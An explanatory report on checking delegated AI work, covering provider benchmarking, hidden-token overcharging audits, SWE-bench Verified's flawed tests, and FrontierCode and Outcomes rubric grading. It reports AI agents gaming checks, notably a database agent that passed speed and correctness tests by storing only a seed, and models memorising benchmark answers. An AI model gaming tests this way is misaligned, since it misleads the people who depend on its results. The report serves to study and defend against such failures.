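Moonshot AI competes with the providers it grades, so a comparison by someone else is useful. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) on 9 November. The index covers 103 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. As a reference, the company runs each of six open-weight models on its own servers. It gives the endpoints and the reference the same tests of tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. It repeats each test 3 to 25 times to estimate how much the scores vary by chance, and counts an endpoint as below the reference only if the endpoint's whole 95% confidence interval lies below it.

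That was true of 24 endpoints, including two of the 12 for Kimi K3. If all 103 endpoints had matched their references, it would have been true of only two or three by chance. Most of the causes Artificial Analysis found were settings and software faults, such as limits on answer length, reduced reasoning and mishandled tool calls. One GLM-5.3 endpoint capped answers at 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on the reasoning questions, against 63.6% for the reference. Quantization did little visible harm. All three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash with half as many bits per parameter as the reference were statistically in line with it.

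One endpoint scored low on reasoning and long documents, and Artificial Analysis could not observe a cause. Substituting a cheaper model would produce this pattern, but so would an undiscovered bug. A slightly worse substitute might also go unnoticed, because the confidence intervals average about 4 points either side of the score. If a model's developer keeps the parameters private and is the only one to run it, buyers have no independent reference.

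### Why charging by the token rewards over-reporting

Most major providers of reasoning models return only the answer but charge for the reasoning as well. In a sample call in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the answer took 326 tokens and the hidden reasoning took 2,624, so the reasoning accounted for about 89% of the output charge.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that providers could overcharge even for visible text. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The buyer then pays twice as much for the same word. The extra charge is almost all profit, because the provider's main cost depends on the number of tokens the model actually generated. Competition can strengthen this incentive. A provider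 that advertises a 20% lower price per token can report 25% more tokens, earn the same on each answer, and attract buyers who compare only advertised prices.

One defence is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to generate each token, so that buyers can challenge implausible ways of splitting the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that would survive such a challenge is NP-hard, so a provider cannot expect to find it quickly in general. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers give a simple algorithm that splits a few tokens further, checks whether the result is still plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't.

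In tests on a small Llama model's answers to 600 prompts, generated with a high randomness setting, the algorithm added up to 11.2% to the bill when the model excluded only the least likely tokens, and up to 0.28% under the strictest setting tested. In many cases the extra revenue exceeded the computing cost of the plausibility check. The experiments don't show that any provider inflates bills this way.

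Artola Velasco and colleagues recommend charging by the character. This removes the incentive to report a split with more tokens, because every split of a word has the same number of characters. A provider could convert its price using the average number of tokens per character and keep its average profit margin. For the Llama model, it would lose money on roughly 6–8% of answers, typically those with few characters per token, such as answers in languages other than English. A provider could still earn more by making the model wordier. The change also would not solve the problem of hidden reasoning, because the buyer cannot count the characters in reasoning it cannot see.

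### How CoIn audits hidden reasoning

In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a five-step audit by a trusted third party that does not see the full reasoning.

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The two embeddings together form the token's fingerprint.
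2. The provider computes a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, for every fingerprint. It combines these codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code remains. This final code commits the provider to the whole set of tokens.
3. A buyer who doubts a bill selects some of the blocks, 30% by default, and about 10% of the tokens in each. The provider reveals those fingerprints and the codes needed to recompute the final code. If the recomputed code differs, the provider has changed something.
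4. Two small classifiers look for padding. One estimates whether the sampled tokens belong in their block, and the other whether the block is relevant to the answer.
5. If the scores are good enough, the audit ends. Otherwise the buyer selects another block, and so on until the audit passes or no blocks remain. In the latter case the auditor flags the bill, and the buyer can ask the provider to disclose the reasoning.

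The hashes in the third step stop a provider from claiming a higher token count. A provider could still add real but worthless tokens, which the classifiers have to catch. The widely quoted detection rate of 94.7% applies when the provider adds three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. With the same amount of padding, detection fell to about 84.3% if the provider reused tokens from the buyer's question, the genuine reasoning or the answer. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, Sun and colleagues detected the fraud 40.1% of the time. They did not test a provider that uses a small, cheap model to write additional reasoning about the same question, which might be harder to recognise as padding.

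Genuine reasoning can also look suspicious, because models explore ideas that they later abandon. The classifier that compares blocks with answers correctly classified 87.9% of genuine examples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks correctly classified 82.9%. Continuing after a failed round gives any provider, honest or dishonest, more chances to clear itself.

The audit depends on the provider to compute the embeddings, build the tree of hashes and answer the auditor's requests. With blocks of 256 tokens, an honest provider exposed an average of 38% of its blocks as embeddings. When Sun and colleagues had a language model reconstruct the text from the exposed data, it recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. Providers that hide reasoning to stop competitors from training on it may still object to exposing that much.

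### Contracts with a costly second opinion

Buyers can also set payment terms that make honest work more profitable. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) studies a buyer who pays an AI service for code and cannot see which model wrote it. Compiling the code gives a rough indication of quality for almost nothing, while an expert review is more informative but expensive. The contract specifies which compilation results trigger a review, and what the buyer pays without a review and after each possible finding. Finding the best such contract is computationally hard in general but manageable if the provider chooses among only a few models.

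In one of their examples, checking uses up the whole benefit of a deal. A weak model costs the provider nothing and produces code worth nothing. A strong model costs 1 and produces code worth 2. The free indication is the same for both, but a review reveals which model ran and costs the buyer 1. To get the strong model, the buyer has to review the code and pay the provider 1 if it is good. The buyer's gain is then 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, even though good code is worth more than it costs to produce.

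Reviewing jobs at random reduces the cost of reviewing, but there is no best contract, because the buyer can always do better by reviewing less and promising more. Suppose the buyer reviews a share q of jobs and pays only for code that passes a review. Each payment must then be 1/q to cover the provider's cost of 1. The expected payment is still 1, but the expected cost of reviewing falls to q, which leaves the buyer with 1 − q. Reviewing 10% of jobs and paying 10 leaves 0.9, and reviewing 1% and paying 100 leaves 0.99. Garbuz and colleagues prove in general that random inspection can leave the buyer without a best contract.

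The provider would also find such a contract hard to trust, since it would work unpaid 99 times out of 100 and rely on the buyer to run the lottery honestly. Garbuz and colleagues add restrictions so that a best contract exists again, such as barring the buyer from paying more after a review than without one. In the example above, that rule makes reviewing every job optimal once more, and the buyer's gain returns to zero.

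### When random audits make cheating unprofitable

Buyers more often pay for every job and penalise the cheating they discover. Suppose a provider charges $1 per job. The promised model costs it $0.60 to run and a cheaper one $0.20, so substitution saves g = $0.40. The buyer audits a share q of the jobs, each audit detects substitution with probability d, and detection costs the provider a penalty L. An honest provider earns $0.40 per job, and a dishonest one earns $0.80 minus an average penalty of qdL. Cheating therefore does not pay if

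q × d × L > g.

If the buyer audits 5% of jobs and detects 80% of substitutions, the penalty has to exceed $0.40 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $10, or ten times the price of the job. If the only penalty is a $1 refund, the buyer has to audit more than half of all jobs.

False alarms make deterrence more expensive. If an audit wrongly flags an honest job with probability f, an honest provider also loses qfL on average, and the condition becomes q(d − f)L > g. With f = 10%, the penalty has to exceed $11.43, and honest providers lose about $0.06 per job, or 14% of their profit. The difference d − f equals a − b, the earlier pass rate for good results minus the rate for bad ones, so a check that passes both equally often doesn't deter cheating at any penalty.

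The condition also shows why weak detection of small overcharges matters. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider gains less from slight padding, but the expected penalty can fall faster than the gain. If a buyer audits 5% of answers and the penalty is 25 times the overcharge, CoIn's 94.7% detection rate for heavy padding makes the expected penalty 1.18 times the overcharge, so the provider loses money. For slight padding, the detection rate is 40.1% and the expected penalty is only 0.50 times the overcharge, so the provider still profits.

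If each audit costs $4, auditing 5% of jobs adds an average of $0.20 to the cost of each job. Auditing 1% would add only $0.04, but the penalty in the original example would have to exceed $50. A small provider might be unable to pay that, or might refuse, unless it had already deposited a bond.

### Recognised tests, varying outputs and bad work

A provider that recognises an audit can run the right model for that request and a cheaper one for everything else. Half of the test set for the K2 verifier is public, which makes audits easier to recognise. If the provider in the example recognised 90% of audits, the detection rate would fall from 80% to 8% and the necessary penalty would rise from $10 to $100. Buyers can make tests harder to spot by sending unpublished requests from ordinary accounts. They can also wait until after delivery to choose which answers to audit, as in CoIn, if the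 provider has already committed to its records.

A buyer who compares outputs also needs many requests to detect a change of model, because the same model can answer the same request differently. Occasional substitution is particularly hard to detect. If a cheaper model would score 30 points lower on the accuracy index, using it for one request in ten would lower the provider's average by 3 points, which is within the usual margin of error. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes its results as dated snapshots that cover only the period of the test, because providers can change their software and settings at any time.

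A provider that passes every audit may still deliver bad work, because even the reference version of GLM-5.3 got more than a third of the scientific reasoning questions wrong.

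## Code that passes its tests but is not accepted

Software has better automatic checks than most delegated work. Developers write tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check whether it behaves as intended, and they can rerun these on every new attempt with almost no effort. In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, a change that passes the tests still needs a person's approval. The contributor submits it as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, merges it into the shared code or asks for changes.

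SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, grades patches, or sets of edits, by tests alone. It contains 500 problems from 12 Python projects, each consisting of a reported fault and the project's code before someone fixed it. An agent writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. The agent solves a problem only if every test passes. AI companies routinely quoted the percentage of problems solved when they released new models, and a buyer could easily read it as the share of real faults an agent would fix.

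### What maintainers thought of the patches

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that interpretation in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had been passed by 265 patches and failed by the other 31, which METR included to estimate how often good work fails the tests.

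The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. METR helped the agents somewhat by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers not to object to missing tests. The projects' own automated checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so the maintainers had to rely on reading the patches and on being told that the patches had passed an automated grader.

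Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved 68% of them, so METR divides each model's approval rate by 0.68. If the maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%, which means its patches were approved half as often as the human fixes. Every human fix passes the tests, so the models' test scores need no adjustment.

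On average, the models' approval rate was 34.9 percentage points below their score on the tests, or 24.2 points below after the adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of all patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have approved about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Based on these averages, the share is about 60% before the adjustment and 41% after it.

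The same averages give an estimate of b, the chance that a bad result passes. If maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, as METR assumes, then at the adjusted rate 66% of the patches were bad, and about 36% of those passed. Without the adjustment, b is about 45%. The tests were still useful because, at the adjusted rate, 59% of the patches that passed were good, compared with 34% of all patches.

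### How far to trust the adjustment

Dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never approve bad ones. If they also approved 10% of the bad ones, only about 52% of the passing patches would be good, rather than 59%. The 59% estimate could also be too low. METR notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have made the baseline too high and the models look worse than they were.

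The baseline also rests on only 47 fixes, so the true approval rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty, so the size of the gap is less certain than they suggest, but a gap remains at any plausible baseline.

A more lenient standard produced much the same result. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how far each patch had got towards something they would merge, and METR counted patches above 80% as good enough. About 85% of the human fixes reached that level. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness over final details does not explain the gap.

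### Why maintainers rejected them

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the reported problem, some solved it but broke other code, and some worked but fell short on quality, for instance by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. A delegator can tidy up a badly written patch that works, or send it back, but a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem may reach users before anyone notices.

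The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the approval rate barely rose, but on many problems the fault changed from failing the tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 wrote clearly lower-quality code than the Anthropic models. A delegator who saw only the test scores would have missed most of these differences.

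METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises after getting comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one benchmark, one way of running the agents, and models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its rates don't apply to the agents people use in late 2026.

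There is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and approval rates is growing. Approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to narrow over time.

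### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The tests also rejected some correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) presented an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests, the problem description or both.

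In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required one particular solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was named in the human fix but not in the task, so a working patch that used a different name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, the human fix for one mathematical function corrected three separate faults. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

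Both flaws arise because the tests came from the same pull request as the human fix. The tests check for what one developer happened to do, including choices nobody asked for. A delegator who writes tests before the work starts has no finished solution to copy, but the specification must still include every name and behaviour the tests depend on.

An honest agent that could solve none of the 82 flawed problems would score at most 83.6% on all 500. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months. OpenAI argues that further gains would increasingly reflect whether a model had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the human fixes or the exact wording of tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter that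 the task did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 problems. This doesn't necessarily contradict the audit, because the two measured different things. OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed and checked whether the tests could reject working code. METR checked whether a maintainer would merge particular patches that had failed the tests, and a maintainer can reject working code for its quality. With only 27 problems, the true rate of wrongful rejection could also be as high as 19%.

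Memorised answers matter most to someone choosing a model by its score. A delegator's new task has no published fix for the model to remember, but narrow and incomplete tests still cause trouble. Replacing the benchmark did not solve that problem. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and in July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants anyone who publishes a ranking to include the results of such audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a separate score on the sounder tasks.

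### The database that stopped storing data

More careful auditing would have removed many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Some false acceptances are harder to prevent, because the people who write the specification and tests don't realise anything is missing. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe one from their own work. They asked an agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that stores and retrieves values by name. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test.

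It had achieved this by no longer storing the values. The benchmark generated its data from a seed, a starting number from which a program can reproduce the same sequence. The new version kept the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark read it. A customer's order or an uploaded photograph cannot be recalculated from a seed, so the database would have been useless for real data.

Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they specify. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The model gap is the difference between test conditions and real use, where "model" means a picture of the environment, not a language model. The benchmark used predictable values, unlike those in real use. *One question I'd ask every team building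 agents* (Lorica, 2026) gives a medical example of a model gap, in which a device meant for patients was tested only by trained nurses.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both from an evaluation gap, where the specification is right and the test conditions are realistic but the check does not enforce the specification.

| Gap | How it could appear in the database task | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | The specification does not mention keeping users' values | Add the requirement |
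| Model gap | The test values follow a predictable pattern | Test with unpredictable values |
| Evaluation gap | The specification says values must survive a crash, but no test causes a crash | Add a test that crashes the database |

Fixing only the benchmark or only the written requirements could still have left a gap. Unpredictable test values would have prevented this particular shortcut, but the agent might still have kept everything in temporary memory and lost it at the next restart. If the requirements had covered storage but the benchmark had stayed the same, the faulty version would still have passed the tests, though a reviewer would have had a clear reason to reject it.

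Any of the three can explain a rejected SWE-bench patch. Bug reports rarely describe a project's conventions, so many of the quality complaints in the METR study point to a requirement gap. Patches that passed without solving the problem often point to an evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues also cite Wang, Pradel and Liu, who found that 7.8% of the patches SWE-bench Verified counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

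A formal proof can close the evaluation gap but neither of the others, because it shows only that the program meets the written requirements under the stated conditions. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed for software that has to work in a changing world, but they make an exception for tightly bounded tasks. For example, the specification for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can state the right output for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. That would close both gaps for the sums, but the circuit might still be too slow or use too much power.

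Agents make these old problems worse because they can try many versions quickly and learn from each test result what will pass. According to Krentsel and colleagues, adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect if they all work from the same incomplete specification and benchmark. That seems right for requirements only the delegator knows, such as which refunds need a manager's approval. It is less convincing for the database, because any reviewer with ordinary software knowledge could have noticed that nothing was being saved.

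For work that matters, Krentsel and colleagues recommend withholding some test data from the agent during development and then releasing the new version in stages. The delegator can test the new version on recorded requests, run it alongside the old one without showing users its answers, and then release it to a small group of users while keeping a way to switch back. Each stage is closer to real use and takes more time. For the database, a monitor could also compare what users saved with what they got back.

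### FrontierCode's six kinds of check

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. To narrow the requirement gap, it asked maintainers to write down what they would want before merging a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, written by more than 20 of the projects' maintainers. An agent receives a short task description and the project's general guidelines for testing and style, and has to infer the other requirements from the code.

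The benchmark combines six kinds of check. The last column lists a fault that each could miss, given how it works.

| Check | How it works | Passes if | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical test | Runs hidden tests on the agent's code | Every test passes | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Command | Builds the project or runs its style checker | The command finishes without an error | Anything the tool doesn't examine |
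| Reverse-classical test | Runs the agent's own tests on the old code | The tests fail | Tests that fail for a trivial reason |
| Adaptive test | A language model adjusts the hidden tests or the code to fit the agent's choice of names and wording, then runs the tests | The adjusted tests pass | A fault that the adjustment hides |
| Scope | Checks which files changed, by how much and sometimes where | The changes stay within set limits | A small but harmful change |
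| Prompt | A language model reads the changes and answers a written question about quality | The score reaches a threshold | Whatever the model misjudges |

The adaptive test addresses the fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. If an agent named its function `read_annotation` instead of `get_annotation`, the model could change the name in the tests and run them as usual. Running the tests is still mechanical, but the result now depends partly on whether the model adjusted them correctly.

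Tests that agents write for their own code often pass on both the old and the new code, so they can't show whether the fault is gone. The reverse-classical test excludes these by requiring each test to fail on the old code, but this requirement is easy to meet. If the task is to add a function, any test that calls the function fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test never checks what the function returns.

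Scope checks can catch changes outside the task, which ordinary tests miss. An agent that fixes a fault and also reorganises five unrelated files may pass every test, but the maintainer has to read all the changes. Scope checks may also wrongly reject a good fix if it changes a file the task's author hadn't thought of.

### Blocking criteria and attacks on the rubric

Every criterion in a FrontierCode rubric is either blocking or non-blocking. A maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails a blocking criterion, which can concern speed or scope as well as correctness. Non-blocking criteria cover things such as readability and style. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

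Suppose a rubric has two blocking criteria with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and two non-blocking ones with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. A patch that fails only the 0.2 criterion scores 80%, but one that fails only the 0.3 criterion scores zero, although the weights alone would give it 70%. Blocking criteria avoid the weakness of Ye and Tan's weighted contracts, in which a worker could compensate for failing an essential condition. But whoever writes the rubric has to decide correctly which criteria are essential, because a good patch scores zero if it fails a criterion wrongly marked as blocking.

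Before a rubric goes into use, its author tries to break it. In what Lu and colleagues call a hack report, the author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. If this works, the rubric is too loose. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If that solution fails, the rubric is too strict. Devin also looks for ways to cheat and may find tricks that a person would not think of.

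The author then calibrates the rubric by writing four solutions meant to score at different points from 0 to 100%. A rubric that gives a careless solution and an excellent one nearly the same score needs more work. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review each task, and researchers solve a random selection to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

These steps find individual false acceptances and false rejections, but too few to estimate how often either occurs. The author also knows the rubric, so their alternative solution may share assumptions with it that a stranger's solution wouldn't. A blind review like METR's, in which other maintainers judge patches that had passed, would provide stronger evidence. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any pull request that meets the standards, but they report no such review. Maintainers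 in the METR study rejected almost a third of the human fixes their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's rubric may not match a colleague's judgement.

The method is also labor-intensive. Each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours, and the full set took over 6,000. That can be worthwhile for a benchmark that many companies use repeatedly, but someone delegating a single repair would spend far more time on the rubric than on doing the repair themselves. They could still use the quicker parts of the method, such as running the agent's tests on the old code, limiting which files the agent may change, and stating the essential criteria in a contract beforehand.

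### A warning message worth the whole score

Lu and colleagues illustrate their rubrics with a task from a C++ project called jsonschema. The program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the agent has to create one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for all of them. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and print to standard error, the channel for error messages, even if the user has not asked for detailed output.

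Some of the warnings run over several lines. One of the blocking criteria requires the whole message to go through the new function, as in this shortened version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
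std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print exactly the same text in the same place, so a test of the program's output gives the same result for both. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, Claude Opus 4.8's version would send only the first line of each warning to the file and still print the remaining lines on the screen. Claude Opus 4.8 fails the criterion and scores zero on the task, however well it did everything else.

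The argument for the criterion is that the agent was told to "encapsulate all warning logs" in the new function, and the second line of a warning is part of the warning. A single function is also useful mainly because it lets a developer change how warnings work in one place, which the agent's version prevents. But the agent was also told to use the function wherever the program prints a message that starts with "warning:", and the later lines don't start that way. An agent could reasonably conclude that they should stay as they were.

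A careful contributor could work out from the purpose of the task that a warning should not be split between two channels, whereas no contributor could have guessed the name `get_annotation`, which was arbitrary and had no bearing on whether the code worked. A maintainer can therefore fairly insist on the criterion, but a score of zero is harder to defend as a measure of how useful the agent's work was. The maintainer would leave a one-line comment and the agent would probably fix the problem in a minute, but FrontierCode, like the METR study, judges a patch without giving the agent a chance to revise it.

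A delegator who cared about this could also have added a sentence to the request. Lu and colleagues deliberately leave such requirements out to measure whether an agent can infer them. That measurement is useful for choosing an agent, but it is no reason for a delegator to leave requirements unstated.

### What the 81% figure refers to

Lu and colleagues support their claim of better grading with a figure of 81%, which they describe in two ways. In the summary, they report that FrontierCode's false-positive rate, or how often it accepts bad solutions, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Later, they report that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, which they define to include rejecting good solutions as well.

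These claims can differ a great deal. If a benchmark made 10 false acceptances and 30 false rejections, cutting the false acceptances by 81% would reduce total errors by only 20%, from 40 to about 32. A delegator worried about bad code and an agent developer worried about unfair grading would both want to know which claim is correct. The comparison with SWE-bench Pro is also less impressive because OpenAI found many broken tasks in it a month later.

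### Current scores

When FrontierCode launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks (Main) and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (27 October 2026) introduced harder tasks and compared the results with those for version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
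| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

A model's pass rate is at least as high as its score, and usually higher, because a patch that meets all the blocking criteria can still lose points for style. For example, if Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 90% on the patches that passed, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 51% of its patches had passed.

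Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Some of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This is close to the too-wide tests that OpenAI criticised, where an agent failed for not fixing faults the task didn't mention. The difference again depends on whether the agent could have inferred the requirement from the task and the code, which has to be judged case by case.

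The maintainers' code did not always meet the standard either. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found cases that the original changes had overlooked. One of its automated audits found a security hole in a project's published code.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. In September, its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised SWE-2's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. In the table, SWE-2 ranks third on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0, so the new version is less favorable to Cognition's own model. The drop does not suggest that SWE-2 had merely learned the quirks of the old version, because its lead over Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from, is about the same on both versions, at 5.8 and 6.2 points.

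Outsiders have few ways to check the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes the figures on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Cognition's leaderboard. The page notes that version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution online. When Cognition launched the benchmark, it had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then learn the answers in training. Keeping the tasks secret protects the scores from this contamination, which affected SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed the flaws in that benchmark's tests.

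## A second model that grades the work against a rubric

A spreadsheet or a market report usually has no equivalent of a test suite, but the delegator can list what the work must contain and have a model check each point. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a feature called Outcomes that does this inside Claude Managed Agents, the company's service for running agents on its servers. The worker receives the grader's feedback and can revise the work, whereas in FrontierCode, which also uses a model to judge some criteria, the score is final.

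### One run, from rubric to result

The delegator supplies a task description, a rubric and, optionally, a limit on the number of rounds of work and grading. The default limit is three and the maximum is 20. The worker saves its files, and a separate grader checks them against each criterion. If the files fall short, the worker receives the grader's explanation and starts another round.

Nowicki and Bhat (2026) show a complete run in *Outcomes*, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the worker. The task was to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast chargers for electric cars in the United States. The task description listed seven topics, and the rubric defined what counted as covering each one. For demand charges, which utilities base on a customer's peak power use, the brief had to state a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. It also had to give one charging company's net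 profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, and cite the report itself on the website of the SEC, the US financial regulator. The grader had to open every cited page, find the quoted words and decide whether they supported the claim.

The first draft met the requirements for five topics, but it gave no figure for demand charges and cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company. The worker added a price of $20 per kilowatt and found a document on the SEC's website. The grader rejected this draft too, because the document was a press release that EVgo had filed with the SEC. The third draft cited EVgo's annual report and passed. The run took just under 13 minutes.

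Under the rubric's wording, the grader should have rejected the third draft too. The quotation supporting EVgo's loss contains only a table's title and two column dates. The annual report also cannot have been the most recent report, because it covers 2024, the session's log is dated May 2026, and listed US companies report every quarter. Nowicki and Bhat present the run as a success and mention neither problem.

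Each grading round has one of five results:

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The grader found that the work meets the rubric | The session goes idle |
| Needs revision | The work falls short and iterations remain | The worker starts another round |
| Maximum iterations reached | The work still falls short and no iterations remain | The worker sends a closing message and the session goes idle |
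| Failed | The rubric does not fit the deliverable, for instance because it contradicts the description | The session goes idle |
| Interrupted | The user stopped the work | The user can set a new outcome |

A run that reaches the maximum ends without having met the rubric and is not graded again. The session goes idle, as it does after a success, and the worker's files can still be downloaded. A program that collects the files whenever the session goes idle would deliver rejected work as if the grader had accepted it, so the delegator has to read the result first. "Failed" is also easy to misread, because it means that the rubric and the task don't match and does not measure the quality of the work.

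### What the grader sees

The grader has its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account when it responds. According to Nowicki and Bhat, the grader sees the rubric and the worker's files but not the worker's reasoning, and it uses the same model and tools as the worker. A new grader checks everything again in each round. The delegator sees the grader's verdict and explanation, but not how the grader reached them.

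The grader works in a separate context, so it has to check the files instead of relying on the worker's account of them. This protects against the false work reports described earlier. For example, the grader has to reopen the page to check a quotation that the worker got wrong from memory and had no reason to look up again. But if the worker misinterpreted an accounting term, a grader running on the same model may well make the same mistake. This fits Lu, Teehan and colleagues' finding that models gain least from checking their own answers.

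Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic, found that using a separate grader was not enough when he built a similar loop for designing websites and writing applications. His early graders identified real faults but rated them as minor and approved the work. He read the logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote the grader's instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable to him, and the grader still missed bugs in parts of the applications that it hadn't explored thoroughly.

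### Checkable and vague criteria

Anthropic's example rubric is for a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that estimates what a company is worth from the cash it is expected to generate. One of its 12 criteria is that the spreadsheet "uses historical revenue data from the last 5 fiscal years". A grader can count the years and compare the figures with the company's accounts. Another is that growth assumptions are "explicitly stated and reasonable". A grader can easily check whether they are stated, but "reasonable" is open to wide interpretation. A delegator could instead require each year's growth to stay within the range of the past five years unless the spreadsheet cites a specific reason, such as a signed contract.

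Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders approve everything by default. If the rubric only says a brief must cover demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the brief without opening a source. They advise delegators to require evidence for each verdict, such as a page the grader has fetched or a formula it has traced. They suggest ruling out likely shortcuts and telling the grader what to ignore, so it does not send work back over trivial points of style.

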